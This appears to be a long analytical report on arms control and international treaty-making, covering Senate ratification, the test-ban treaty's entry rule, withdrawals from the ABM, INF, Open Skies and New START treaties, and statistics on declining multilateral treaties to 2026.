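By then the Senate had approved 21 of Obama's 38 treaties. Between 1930 and 1999 it had approved an average of just over 15 treaties a year. Debating a contested treaty takes time that the Senate's leaders want for other business, so most treaties approved in recent years passed by unanimous consent. That procedure lets one senator hold up a treaty, much as one state can at the CCW.

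These figures cover every subject, from fishing to extradition, and part of the fall can be explained without Senate obstruction. The United States already has tax and extradition treaties with most of the countries it wants them with. Presidents also make about 93% of international agreements without a vote in either chamber of Congress after negotiations end. Hathaway and her co-authors note that such agreements continued at a healthy rate while treaties declined, which suggests that the Senate was a large part of the problem. This evidence does not show whether states worldwide are making fewer treaties.

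This route is harder to use for arms control, because senators have usually insisted on a treaty. An important precedent dates from 1972, when President Richard Nixon submitted the SALT I limits on missile launchers to both houses of Congress, which approved them by ordinary majorities. A later president could try the same, but would need to persuade senators to give up some of their power.

The rule also gives other governments less reason to make concessions for an American signature during negotiations, because they know ratification may not follow. But a treaty that wins two-thirds of the Senate has supporters in both parties, so it may be more likely to survive a change of president.

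### The 44 states of the test-ban treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed any 65 states to ratify it before it could enter into force, and the nuclear ban treaty needed any 50, so no single state could block either. The test-ban treaty needs ratification by all 44 states on its list of countries with nuclear reactors.

The list was meant to prevent the treaty from taking effect without the states that mattered most. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to give up testing while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test. But the rule also gave each of the 44 states a veto. Even if each had independently had a 99% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would have been only 64%.

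Nine of the 44 required ratifications are now missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. More than 170 other states have ratified, but the treaty cannot enter into force without these nine.

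The treaty has had some effect anyway. Its network of monitoring stations already operates and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. No other country has openly tested since 1998, although the United States alleges that China conducted a small test in 2020. The main loss is in verification, because nobody can demand the treaty's inspections at the site of a suspected test until the treaty enters into force. Those inspections were meant to settle disputes like the one over the alleged Chinese test.

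A lower threshold would have brought the treaty into force long ago among states that mostly had no plans to test. It would have allowed inspections on their territory, but not in China or the United States. The drafters had to choose between a treaty that could take effect without the nuclear powers and one that those powers could block.

### The landmine route

Campaigners against anti-personnel mines faced the same choice in 1996. The CCW's parties had just tightened the rules on mines but would not ban them, since China, Russia and others wanted to keep them. Canada and a group of like-minded states then left the forum. Their route had four steps:

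1. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. No consensus forum had to approve a mandate.
2. Volunteers led by Austria drafted the text, and only states that endorsed the goal of a ban could take full part in the final talks.
3. Those talks took place in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay of several years. The others refused, and the Americans withdrew.
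4. In December 1997, 122 states signed. The treaty needed 40 ratifications from any states and entered into force in March 1999.

Other states used the same method for cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty also relied on majority voting, but within the UN.

The drawback of the landmine route is that major powers stay outside. China, India, Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban. Even so, its parties have destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, open trade in mines has almost stopped, and the United States followed most of the ban's rules for years. But Russia has since laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and several of Russia's neighbours have left the treaty.

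After the 2021 failure on autonomous weapons, Amnesty International compared the situation to the conditions that had led to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Løvold now argues that states serious about a treaty must seek it outside the CCW. They have a good case on numbers, since the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted outnumber the 50 or so that attended Canada's first conference in 1996.

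But armies had come to see anti-personnel mines as only modestly useful, and many could do without them, whereas the leading military powers expect autonomous weapons to matter more each year. A treaty without those powers could still keep autonomous weapons out of many arsenals and discourage some exports. It would not limit the forces of Russia, which is fighting a war with drones, or of the United States, so their rivals would have little reason to limit their own. Supporters of a treaty also have to decide when to leave the current talks. Leaving now would let the main objectors blame them for abandoning the talks, but if they stay until 2028 and the experts fail again, they will have spent two more years in a forum where those objectors have a veto.

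## How treaties end and why they are not replaced

A single state can often block a new treaty and can also leave an existing one. Between 2002 and 2026, five agreements that had limited Russian and American forces or opened them to observation stopped operating between the two countries, and the two have not replaced any of them. In the past, when a treaty between them ended, they usually had another ready or nearly ready. For example, START I expired in December 2009, and New START entered into force 14 months later.

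### Four ways a treaty stops working

The general rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. A state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty itself allows, with the consent of all the other parties, or on one of a few other grounds that the convention lists. Arms control treaties mostly stop working in one of four ways:

- Withdrawal: a party gives notice and leaves when the notice period ends. This ends a two-party treaty altogether, while a larger one normally continues among the remaining members.
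- Expiry: the treaty reaches a date written into it, and the parties have not extended it.
- Suspension: a party stops carrying out its duties but remains a member.
- Violation and response: one party breaks the treaty and another stops observing it in return. A serious breach of a two-party treaty entitles the victim to suspend or end it.

*Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that a state that ignores the conditions for leaving a treaty remains a party and may be in breach. Its status can then be in doubt for years. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the NPT in March 1993 and suspended it one day before the required three months ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. The other parties have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a party.

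### Why states insist on a way out

Under the Vienna Convention, states may not leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The lawyers who prepared the convention disagreed about which treaties imply that right. In 1963 one of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed that states could leave alliances and most trade agreements but that disarmament treaties should last indefinitely. The final text did not settle the question, so a government that wants to be sure it can leave an arms treaty needs a withdrawal clause.

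Helfer describes withdrawal clauses as tools for managing risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government expects a treaty to bring it a benefit of 2, but sees a one-in-five chance that a new threat will appear, in which case the treaty's limits would cause it a loss of 10. Without a withdrawal clause, the treaty is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, and the government refuses to sign. If a clause would cut the loss to 3, the treaty is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, and it signs. The clause also lets its rival leave, which makes the treaty less dependable. But even if this halved the benefit to 1, the treaty would still be worth 0.2.

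*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises earlier work suggesting that states also join environmental treaties more readily when they can leave, especially if the notice period is long. Long notice gives the other members time to react, but it also keeps the departing state exposed for longer.

American presidents have used withdrawal clauses to reassure sceptics at home. When Bill Clinton decided in 1995 to seek a complete ban on nuclear tests, he promised to consider withdrawing under the treaty's "supreme interests" clause if the weapons laboratories could no longer vouch for a vital type of warhead. The Senate rejected the treaty despite this assurance.

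### From the ABM Treaty to Open Skies

The table gives the reasons that governments stated at the time.

| Treaty | What happened | Stated reason | The other side's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABM | US withdrawal, June 2002 | Defence against missiles from "rogue" states | A mistake |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Russian suspension, 2007, and withdrawal, 2023 | NATO's enlargement and its refusal to ratify an update | Russia still had troops in Georgia and Moldova |
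| INF | US withdrawal, August 2019 | A banned Russian missile, and China's absence | The missile was legal, and American launchers were not |
| Open Skies | US withdrawal, 2020, then Russian, 2021 | Russian limits on flights | Allies might pass images to Washington |
| New START | Russian suspension, 2023, then expiry, 2026 | American support for Ukraine | The suspension had no legal force |

Russia was complying with the ABM Treaty when the United States left it, according to Perkovich's essay *No Losers*. American officials wanted to be free to build defences against states such as Iran and North Korea. Russia reacted mildly in public, but the day after the treaty ended, it announced that it would no longer honour START II, a land-based missile agreement that had never taken effect.

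The treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft of two blocs, one of which dissolved within months of the signing. The parties agreed on an updated version in 1999, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova, which Russia said was a separate matter. Russia suspended the original treaty in December 2007 and withdrew in November 2023, after Finland had joined NATO. NATO members then suspended the treaty.

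The INF Treaty ended after a long dispute over a violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied this and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. Years of meetings did not resolve the dispute, and in February 2019 the United States suspended the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. It added that China, which had never been a party, was free to build the same missiles. Perkovich agrees that Russia cheated, but suggests that its leaders may have thought the military balance had shifted against them since 1987, when the treaty was signed, which would have given them a reason to cheat or leave.

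The Open Skies Treaty let more than 30 countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left in November 2020, objecting that Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's border. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to share their images with the United States, was not satisfied with their answers, and left a year later. The treaty is still in force for the other members, but they can no longer use it to fly over Russia, which most of them joined to observe.

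According to Perkovich, Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. This fits the ABM and INF treaties, but Russia also withdrew openly from two of the five treaties.

### New START

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments used that extension in February 2021, so after 5 February 2026 they could keep the limits only through a new treaty or an informal agreement.

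Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would not resume the treaty unless France and Britain joined arms control talks and the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. He later promised to keep to the treaty's central limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and within months it had stopped sending Russia most of the data the treaty required. American officials judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but were confident that there had been no large-scale violation.

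Much of the monitoring had stopped well before the treaty expired. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never restarted them, and the data exchanges broke down in 2023. The expiry ended the legal ceilings, the duty to resume inspections and the promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites. It also ended the agreed definitions of a deployed warhead and launcher, so both governments can claim to respect a limit of 1,550 warheads while counting them differently.

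Both countries keep spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (Knox, 2026) estimates that each could add hundreds of weapons within weeks, and that their deployed forces could double within a few years.

Many commentators said the end of New START left the American and Russian arsenals without limits for the first time since 1972, but that depends on which limits one counts. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention an objection from Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START. SALT I expired in 1977 and SALT II never took effect, so the superpowers had no binding limits on their offensive missiles for years afterwards. But the ABM Treaty still limited their defences, and both sides said they would respect the SALT ceilings.

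### The offer to keep the limits

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded "like a good idea", but his government never formally answered. On the day the treaty expired, he called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that people who feared a new arms race were ignoring that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023 (National Institute for Public Policy (2026)).

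American officials also thought the treaty covered too little. The State Department's Christopher Yeaw divided the three largest arsenals into six blocks, one long-range and one shorter-range for each country, and said that New START had covered only two (RFE/RL's *New START*). The United States wanted a new agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and restrain China's growing force. China refused to join talks "at this stage" and said that Russia and the United States should cut their own arsenals first (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, but his officials kept asking for one that included China.

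American envoys had discussed New START with Russian officials during talks on Ukraine in Abu Dhabi. One source told Axios (2026) that both sides would observe the treaty's limits for at least six months while they negotiated. The Russian government's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed "an understanding" that talks should start soon, but said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension" (Fortune (2026)). Yeaw said on 17 February that he knew of no agreement to quietly observe the limits.

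If there was an understanding, the part about negotiations was not carried out. In August, six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had declined a dialogue. By December, no negotiations had begun.

Both governments may have kept to the numerical limits for longer. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament in February that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did, and neither government has announced that it has exceeded them. But compliance is hard to check. Each side can count the other's silos and bombers by satellite, but it might never know if a submarine left port with more warheads on its missiles.

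### Why three parties are harder than two

Two rivals can agree to keep equal forces, so that neither faces a force larger than its own. With three rivals, this is impossible if each worries that the other two might act together. The table shows three ways of dividing warheads, using invented limits.

| Limits: US / Russia / China | US faces | Russia faces | China faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
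| 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,500 / 1,500 / 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Under equal limits, each state faces two rivals whose combined force is twice its own. In the second row, the United States can match both rivals together, but Russia and China each face three times their own force. The third row is closer to the present balance, and there China faces six times its own force.

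Three states cannot each match the combined forces of the other two unless all three have no weapons. If their forces are *a*, *b* and *c*, and the first two states each insist on matching their combined rivals, then *a* ≥ *b* + *c* and *b* ≥ *a* + *c*. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2*c*, so the third state can have no weapons. The most a treaty can guarantee every member is half the combined force of the other two.

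The real arsenals make this harder. The United States had 3,748 warheads in September 2023, and in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's total at about 4,600 and China's at more than 600 (Lewis 2026, *The 700 Club*). The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Equal limits would mean either deep cuts by Russia and the United States or letting China build several times what it has. Unequal limits would make China's inferiority permanent, and China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller. Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons.

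The arithmetic matters less if states do not need to match their rivals. A country that could be sure of having 200 warheads left after an attack by both rivals might be content, whatever the totals. This old stability argument suggests that three equal forces could be safe. But Perkovich reports that the United States believes it must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and defeat both if deterrence fails. He adds that supporters of a larger American force have offered no plausible way to stop Russia and China from responding.

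American missile defences also make it harder for a country with a small nuclear force to be sure it could retaliate. Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, points to Golden Dome, a planned American system with interceptors in space. Perkovich suggests offering China a trade between interceptors and longer-range missiles. The 1922 bargain over battleships and Pacific bases is a precedent, but Japan came to resent its smaller share, and China, as a rising power, might do the same.

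### The Shenzhen declaration

The leaders of the three countries met together for the first time on 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, China. Their short declaration repeated a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It also committed the three countries to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). The rest of the declaration concerned the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court.

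The declaration set no timetable for the dialogue and did not mention limits, reductions or treaty negotiations. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with it (Reuters, 2026). The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the meeting might become a starting point but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks between two or three countries (RIA Novosti).

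Critics noted that little of this was new. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, wrote in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the same three powers, along with Britain and France, had endorsed the 1985 statement in January 2022 and had gone further by naming a world without nuclear weapons as their goal. The five have held regular nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

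The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) observed that Xi Jinping, in his remarks at Shenzhen, did not repeat China's position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. This is a small sign of movement, though an omission from a speech is weak evidence of a change in policy. A three-way dialogue would also be more than China has lately accepted. It last held nuclear arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 and did not continue them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

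Lewis proposes that the dialogue begin with a simple pledge by each president to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the old New START limit, as long as the other two did. He counts 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia, both as of 2022, and about 492 for China, or 642 if China filled all its silos. Nobody would have to dismantle anything, and the missiles and bombers could be counted by satellite. The pledge would not limit warheads, so China could still move towards parity. Lewis presents it as a way to buy time. It would also postpone the argument over unequal limits, because China has room to grow under an equal one.

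### Leaving the landmine ban

Five of Russia's neighbours have left the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which Russia never joined. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. After the required six months, all five withdrawals had taken effect by 20 February 2026. The governments said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their armies needed the freedom to use every means of defence. Lithuania had already left the ban on cluster munitions in March 2025. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in both treaties.

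Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a party at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the mine ban instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several other members objected. The withdrawal rule was meant to bind states when they would be most tempted to use mines, but here it led Ukraine to stop observing the treaty without leaving it.

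The withdrawals show a weakness in bans that the most threatening states never join, although about 160 states remain in the mine ban and mines are not a catastrophic technology. The five governments had given up mines in return for promises from one another and from distant countries, but not from Russia. They accepted this while an invasion seemed unlikely, but after 2022 the stigma against mines was not strong enough to keep them in the treaty. Still, they left openly and after proper notice, so their allies and Russia knew what to expect.

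### The American exit from 66 organisations

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The administration said they were contrary to American interests. Most deal with climate, energy, development, law or human rights, and the best known is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change.

Only two of the 66 deal directly with weapons. The UN Register of Conventional Arms collects voluntary reports on imports and exports of weapons such as tanks and combat aircraft. The Science and Technology Center in Ukraine was set up in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. Neither can inspect or forbid anything. The order did not cover the IAEA, the OPCW, the NPT or the bans on biological and chemical weapons.

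The list is therefore poor evidence that the United States is abandoning the bodies that control dangerous technologies. It may still affect later negotiations, because other governments have to judge whether an American commitment will outlast the president who makes it. Perkovich wrote that after the earlier withdrawals from arms control agreements, many already doubted that American commitments would last.

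## Whether fewer treaties are being made

Losing old treaties matters more if states are also making fewer new ones. The best-known evidence that they are comes from *When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014), which counts the new multilateral treaties (those among more than two states) deposited with the UN Secretary-General. There were between 34 and 37 in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 in the 2000s. Nine were deposited between 2005 and 2010, and none from 2011 to 2013.

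Other records also show a fall, though its size varies greatly. The American row below comes from Buys (2014), *An Empirical Look at U.S. Treaty Practice*, and all the other figures come from Pauwelyn and colleagues.

| Record | 1990s | 2000s | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General | 37 | 20 | −46% |
| Multilateral treaties in the UN Treaty Series | 406 | 262 | −35% |
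| Bilateral treaties in the UN Treaty Series | 12,566 | 9,484 | −25% |
| Multilateral treaties the United States joined | 105 | 62 | −41% |
| Multilateral treaties in France's database, without European ones | 206 | 90 | −56% |
| Multilateral treaties in the Dutch database | 619 | 587 | −5% |

The UN Treaty Series is the UN's published collection of every treaty that governments register with it. Some governments register treaties late, so a count made in 2013 probably missed some from the 2000s.

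The American figures show when the United States joined a treaty, which may be long after other states wrote it. They also count agreements of very unequal importance, such as those admitting new members to NATO. The mix of subjects also changed sharply. The United States joined 21 multilateral treaties on trade and commerce in the 1990s and three in the 2000s, while the number on terrorism rose from none to three.

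Buys also reports that the United States joined 372 multilateral treaties between 1961 and 2009. Subtracting those joined in the 1990s and 2000s leaves 205 for the 29 years before 1990, or about 71 per decade. The United States joined 62 in the 2000s, which is far fewer than in the 1990s but only about an eighth below the pre-1990 average.

### The count to 2026

The next table extends the count to 30 April 2026, using the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General* (2026). It counts each treaty with its own number on that list once, in the year its text was adopted, and excludes protocols, amendments and annexes. This rule gives slightly higher totals than Pauwelyn and colleagues' count, so the two series should not be joined.

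| Period | Commodity agreements | All other treaties | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1980s | 16 | 21 | 37 |
| 1990s | 6 | 35 | 41 |
| 2000s | 4 | 21 | 25 |
| 2010s | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| 2020 to April 2026 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The decline has continued. At the pace of the past six years, the 2020s would end with about eight new treaties. The list now shows four treaties from 2011 to 2013, so the claim that there were none does not hold. They are a food aid convention from 2012 and, from 2013, the Arms Trade Treaty, the Minamata Convention on mercury and an agreement on inland ports in Asia.

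Producers and buyers of coffee, cocoa, sugar, tin and rubber used to sign a new commodity agreement every few years, and these agreements made up 16 of the 37 treaties of the 1980s. Without them, states made as many treaties in the 2000s as in the 1980s, and the 1990s look exceptional. On this reading, the fall that needs explaining came after 2010.

The figures are sometimes misreported. Kravik (2021), in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, writes that the number of new treaties deposited was never below 34 in any year before 2000, but 34 is the figure for a decade. Reading it as a yearly number would imply that treaty-making has fallen by about 95%, when it roughly halved in the 2000s and then roughly halved again.

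### Weapons treaties

The UN list is a poor guide to arms control, because many weapons treaties are deposited elsewhere. The American, British and Russian governments, for example, hold the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention. The table therefore counts arms control agreements separately, starting from SIPRI's (2026) list of those in force, or not yet in force, on 1 January 2026. It drops from that list the conventions on genocide and the protection of civilians, and a 2011 document on military transparency in Europe that is only politically binding. SIPRI omits treaties that have ended, so the table adds seven between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I to the Moscow Treaty.

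| Period | Weapons treaties |
| --- | --- |
| 1960s | 4 |
| 1970s | 8 |
| 1980s | 4 |
| 1990s | 13 |
| 2000s | 6 |
| 2010s | 4 |
| 2020 to 2025 | 0 |

With so few treaties, a gap can easily occur by chance. If weapons treaties arrived at random at the 1980s rate of four a decade, about one six-year period in eleven would have none. At the 1990s rate, about one in 2,400 would have none. The lack of new treaties since 2020 is therefore strong evidence that the boom of the 1990s is over, but weak evidence that states have become worse at making treaties than they were in the 1980s.

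The content of the treaties is more worrying than their number. Three of the six treaties from the 2000s and one of the four from the 2010s deal with small arms in parts of Africa. New START, signed in 2010, is the last treaty to have limited the nuclear forces of a nuclear-armed state.

### What the counts leave out

A count of treaties gives the Chemical Weapons Convention the same weight as a convention on cargo documents. Three of the five treaties on the UN list since 2020 concern commercial law: court-ordered ship sales, rail freight contracts, and documents for goods in transit.

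The tally also leaves out changes to existing treaties, some of which matter more than most new treaties. The UN lists the Paris Agreement of 2015 under the 1992 climate convention, and the Kigali Amendment on HFCs amends the Montreal Protocol, so neither is counted. Such additions also fell on the same UN list, from 31 in the 2000s to 19 in the 2010s and five since 2020, which suggests that states are not simply building on existing treaties instead of making new ones. However, the list omits decisions that bind members without ratification, such as faster phase-outs under the Montreal Protocol.

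Some treaties are missing from the UN list because another body keeps them. Kravik names four such treaties on the law of the sea, including a 2007 convention on removing shipwrecks and a 2018 agreement against unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. Regional treaties are often missing too.

In 2017 the United Nations reported that governments had registered more than 1,400 treaties a year over the previous decade, 10% more than in the decade before. This seems to show that treaty-making is increasing, but the figures count treaties by date of registration, so they include old ones that governments submitted late. Most of the treaties are also bilateral, and a rise in agreements on flights or taxes is little evidence of whether rivals can agree to limit a weapon. In 2020 the United Nations acknowledged that many treaties in force had never been registered, and that registration patterns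 differed by region.

*The End of Treaties?*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, raises a more basic objection. It points out that more treaties are in force than ever before, and suggests that treaty-making may rise and fall without heading towards an end. But the number in force can keep growing during a slowdown, as long as states make more treaties than they lose. The suggestion that treaty-making rises and falls was a fair reading of the evidence in 2014, but treaty-making has not recovered in the 12 years since.

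The choice of baseline also matters, because the 1990s had unusual advantages, including new states that were eager to join international bodies. Vedovi (2022) notes in *Multilateralism Index* that people sometimes call that decade a golden age, and also finds that ratifications of disarmament treaties slowed between 2010 and 2020. This is partly because treaties with almost universal membership have few states left to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and the Biological Weapons Convention 190, according to SIPRI.

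States still use existing institutions. The Global Observatory's *Participation in the Multilateral System Has Held Steady over the Past Decade* (2024), an update to the index, found that states had kept taking part in the system even though its performance had declined. The UN Human Rights Council, for instance, passed more resolutions in 2023 than ever before.

### Four recent treaties

Four agreements since 2023 are the best evidence that states can still make ambitious treaties.

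| Treaty | Adopted | Status in early 2026 | Major powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High seas treaty | June 2023 | In force since 17 January | China is a party. The United States has signed but not ratified. Russia has not signed. |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | May 2024 | Open for signature, not in force | Britain, the European Union, Japan and the United States have signed. China and Russia have not. |
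| Cybercrime convention | December 2024 | Open for signature, not in force | Britain, China, the European Union and Russia have signed. The United States has not. |
| Pandemic agreement | May 2025 | Not yet open for signature | China voted for it and Russia abstained. The United States has left the World Health Organization. |

The high seas treaty covers the ocean beyond any country's waters. Its members can create protected areas there by a three-quarters vote if they fail to reach consensus, although a member that objects on certain grounds can opt out. They must assess the environmental effects of planned activities and share the benefits of genetic material from marine life. The treaty exempts warships, and the state in charge of an activity still decides whether it goes ahead.

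The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, negotiated the convention on AI together with other countries, including the United States. It requires governments to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to offer remedies to people whose rights are harmed. These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each state may either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

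Under the cybercrime convention, states must outlaw acts such as hacking, online fraud and the sharing of child abuse images. They must also help one another collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, which critics fear will assist governments that persecute dissidents. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. States had voted to start the talks by only 79 to 60, and Kravik thought in 2021 that few others were likely to join those that had voted in favour. The UN General Assembly then adopted the text without a vote, and Britain and much of the European Union signed it, although they had opposed the talks. Pessimism about a particular negotiation can therefore be wrong even when fewer treaties are being made overall.

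Under the pandemic agreement, countries would strengthen their defences against outbreaks and share technology on agreed terms. In its central bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous germs, and in return participating drug companies would set aside 20% of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments for the World Health Organization during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The negotiators left the details to an annex. States cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, which it had not done by the end of April 2026. The agreement also denies the World Health Organization any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations.

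These treaties show that governments can still write long, binding texts on new problems, in some cases within four or five years. But all four deal with private conduct, civilian administration or shared resources. The cybercrime convention targets criminals and does not restrict governments' own cyber operations. None of the four requires a military power to give up a capability that a rival might keep, which is the central difficulty in arms control.

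Kravik argues that the states that matter most usually have not joined recent binding treaties. This is true of the bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, but less so of the high seas treaty, which China has joined. The absence of the United States and Russia still limits what that treaty can do.

### The argument that cooperation has become informal

Counting treaties could also be the wrong way to measure cooperation. Pauwelyn and colleagues agree that formal lawmaking has slowed but think informal arrangements are replacing it. Their examples include the G20, the Financial Stability Board and the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep diamonds mined in war zones off the market. The World Health Organization adopted its first treaty, on tobacco, in 2003, but followed it with non-binding strategies on diet in 2004 and alcohol in 2010.

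In *Treaty Stasis* (2014), the lawyer Brian Israel argues that a slowdown in treaty-making may be a sign of success. Once states have agreed on the basic rules in a field, they may need only bilateral deals and non-binding guidance to apply them, and this shift may be "a normal symptom of a properly functioning international legal framework". He says lawyers should choose whichever legal instrument suits the task, as engineers choose materials.

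Space law fits this pattern. States made five general treaties on space between 1967 and 1979, but the last of them, on the Moon, attracted few members. Since then, states have mostly written principles and guidelines on matters such as satellite images and debris. Space agencies have continued to cooperate, and a separate 1998 agreement covers the International Space Station.

But a treaty count looks the same whether states have settled the main rules in a field or keep trying and failing to write new ones. Telling these cases apart requires looking at the attempts. The superpowers tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons, so existing space law did not meet every need they saw. Kravik found failed attempts in several other fields. For example, the Red Cross and the Swiss government spent years seeking better legal protection for prisoners in civil wars. Several states,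 including Russia and the United States, opposed new binding rules, and the effort ended in 2018 without even a non-binding result. This suggests that *Treaty Stasis* describes some fields well but does not explain the whole decline.

States have kept creating informal bodies, whose members meet regularly without a founding treaty or permanent secretariat, while the founding of formal organisations has levelled off. Roger and Rowan (2022), in *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, found that informal bodies make up a growing part of most states' international cooperation. The two kinds of organisation are similar in size, but membership of the informal ones is more fragmented. A state may therefore belong to many groups while some of the countries it most needs to bargain with belong to others.

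The growth of these bodies does not by itself mean that they are replacing treaties. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, distinguish two roles. An informal body can complement a formal one when states are unsure what others want, because it gives them a low-risk place to work out a common position. It can replace a formal one when states want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. Ambiguity and weaker enforcement are reasons to doubt that informal bodies would replace treaties in arms control, where each side wants to know exactly what the other has promised and whether it is keeping its word.

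Informal bodies can also fail to reach agreement. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, decides by consensus. SIPRI reports that Russia has vetoed several additions to the arrangement's control lists, and that a growing number of states have adopted the vetoed controls on their own.

### Three informal agreements on weapons

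The Proliferation Security Initiative grew out of an incident in December 2002, when Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but the United States let it go because it had no legal grounds to seize the cargo. In May 2003 President George W. Bush proposed that countries work together to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction and their parts. Eleven governments published a statement of principles that September. More than 100 have now endorsed it, including Nigeria in 2025, according to SIPRI, but China has not.

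Members train together and share intelligence, but the initiative gave them no new legal powers. To board a foreign ship on the high seas, they still normally need permission from the country whose flag it flies. The informal initiative led to more treaties, because the United States closed part of this gap by signing binding boarding agreements with 11 countries, including Liberia and Panama, where many of the world's merchant ships are registered.

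The results of the Proliferation Security Initiative are hard to judge because governments keep most interceptions secret. American officials often cited as a success the *BBC China*, a ship caught in October 2003 with centrifuge parts for Libya, but a former State Department official later said the operation was separate from the initiative.

The Nuclear Security Summits had the narrower aim of keeping terrorists from obtaining nuclear material. President Barack Obama proposed the first in April 2009, and 47 countries attended it in Washington a year later. Leaders were expected to arrive with pledges, and the next summit served as the deadline for carrying them out. Ukraine, for example, sent away its last highly enriched uranium in 2012. By the American government's count, countries removed or disposed of 3.8 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium between 2009 and 2016, enough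 for more than 150 bombs.

The pledges were voluntary, and nobody inspected the results on behalf of the group. The summits dealt mainly with civilian material, although more than four-fifths of the world's weapons-usable material is in military hands. Russia did not attend the fourth summit, in 2016, and none has been held since. The most durable result may be an amendment strengthening a convention on protecting nuclear material. States had agreed to the amendment in 2005, but too few had ratified it for it to enter into force. The summits put pressure on them to ratify it, and it took effect in May 2016.

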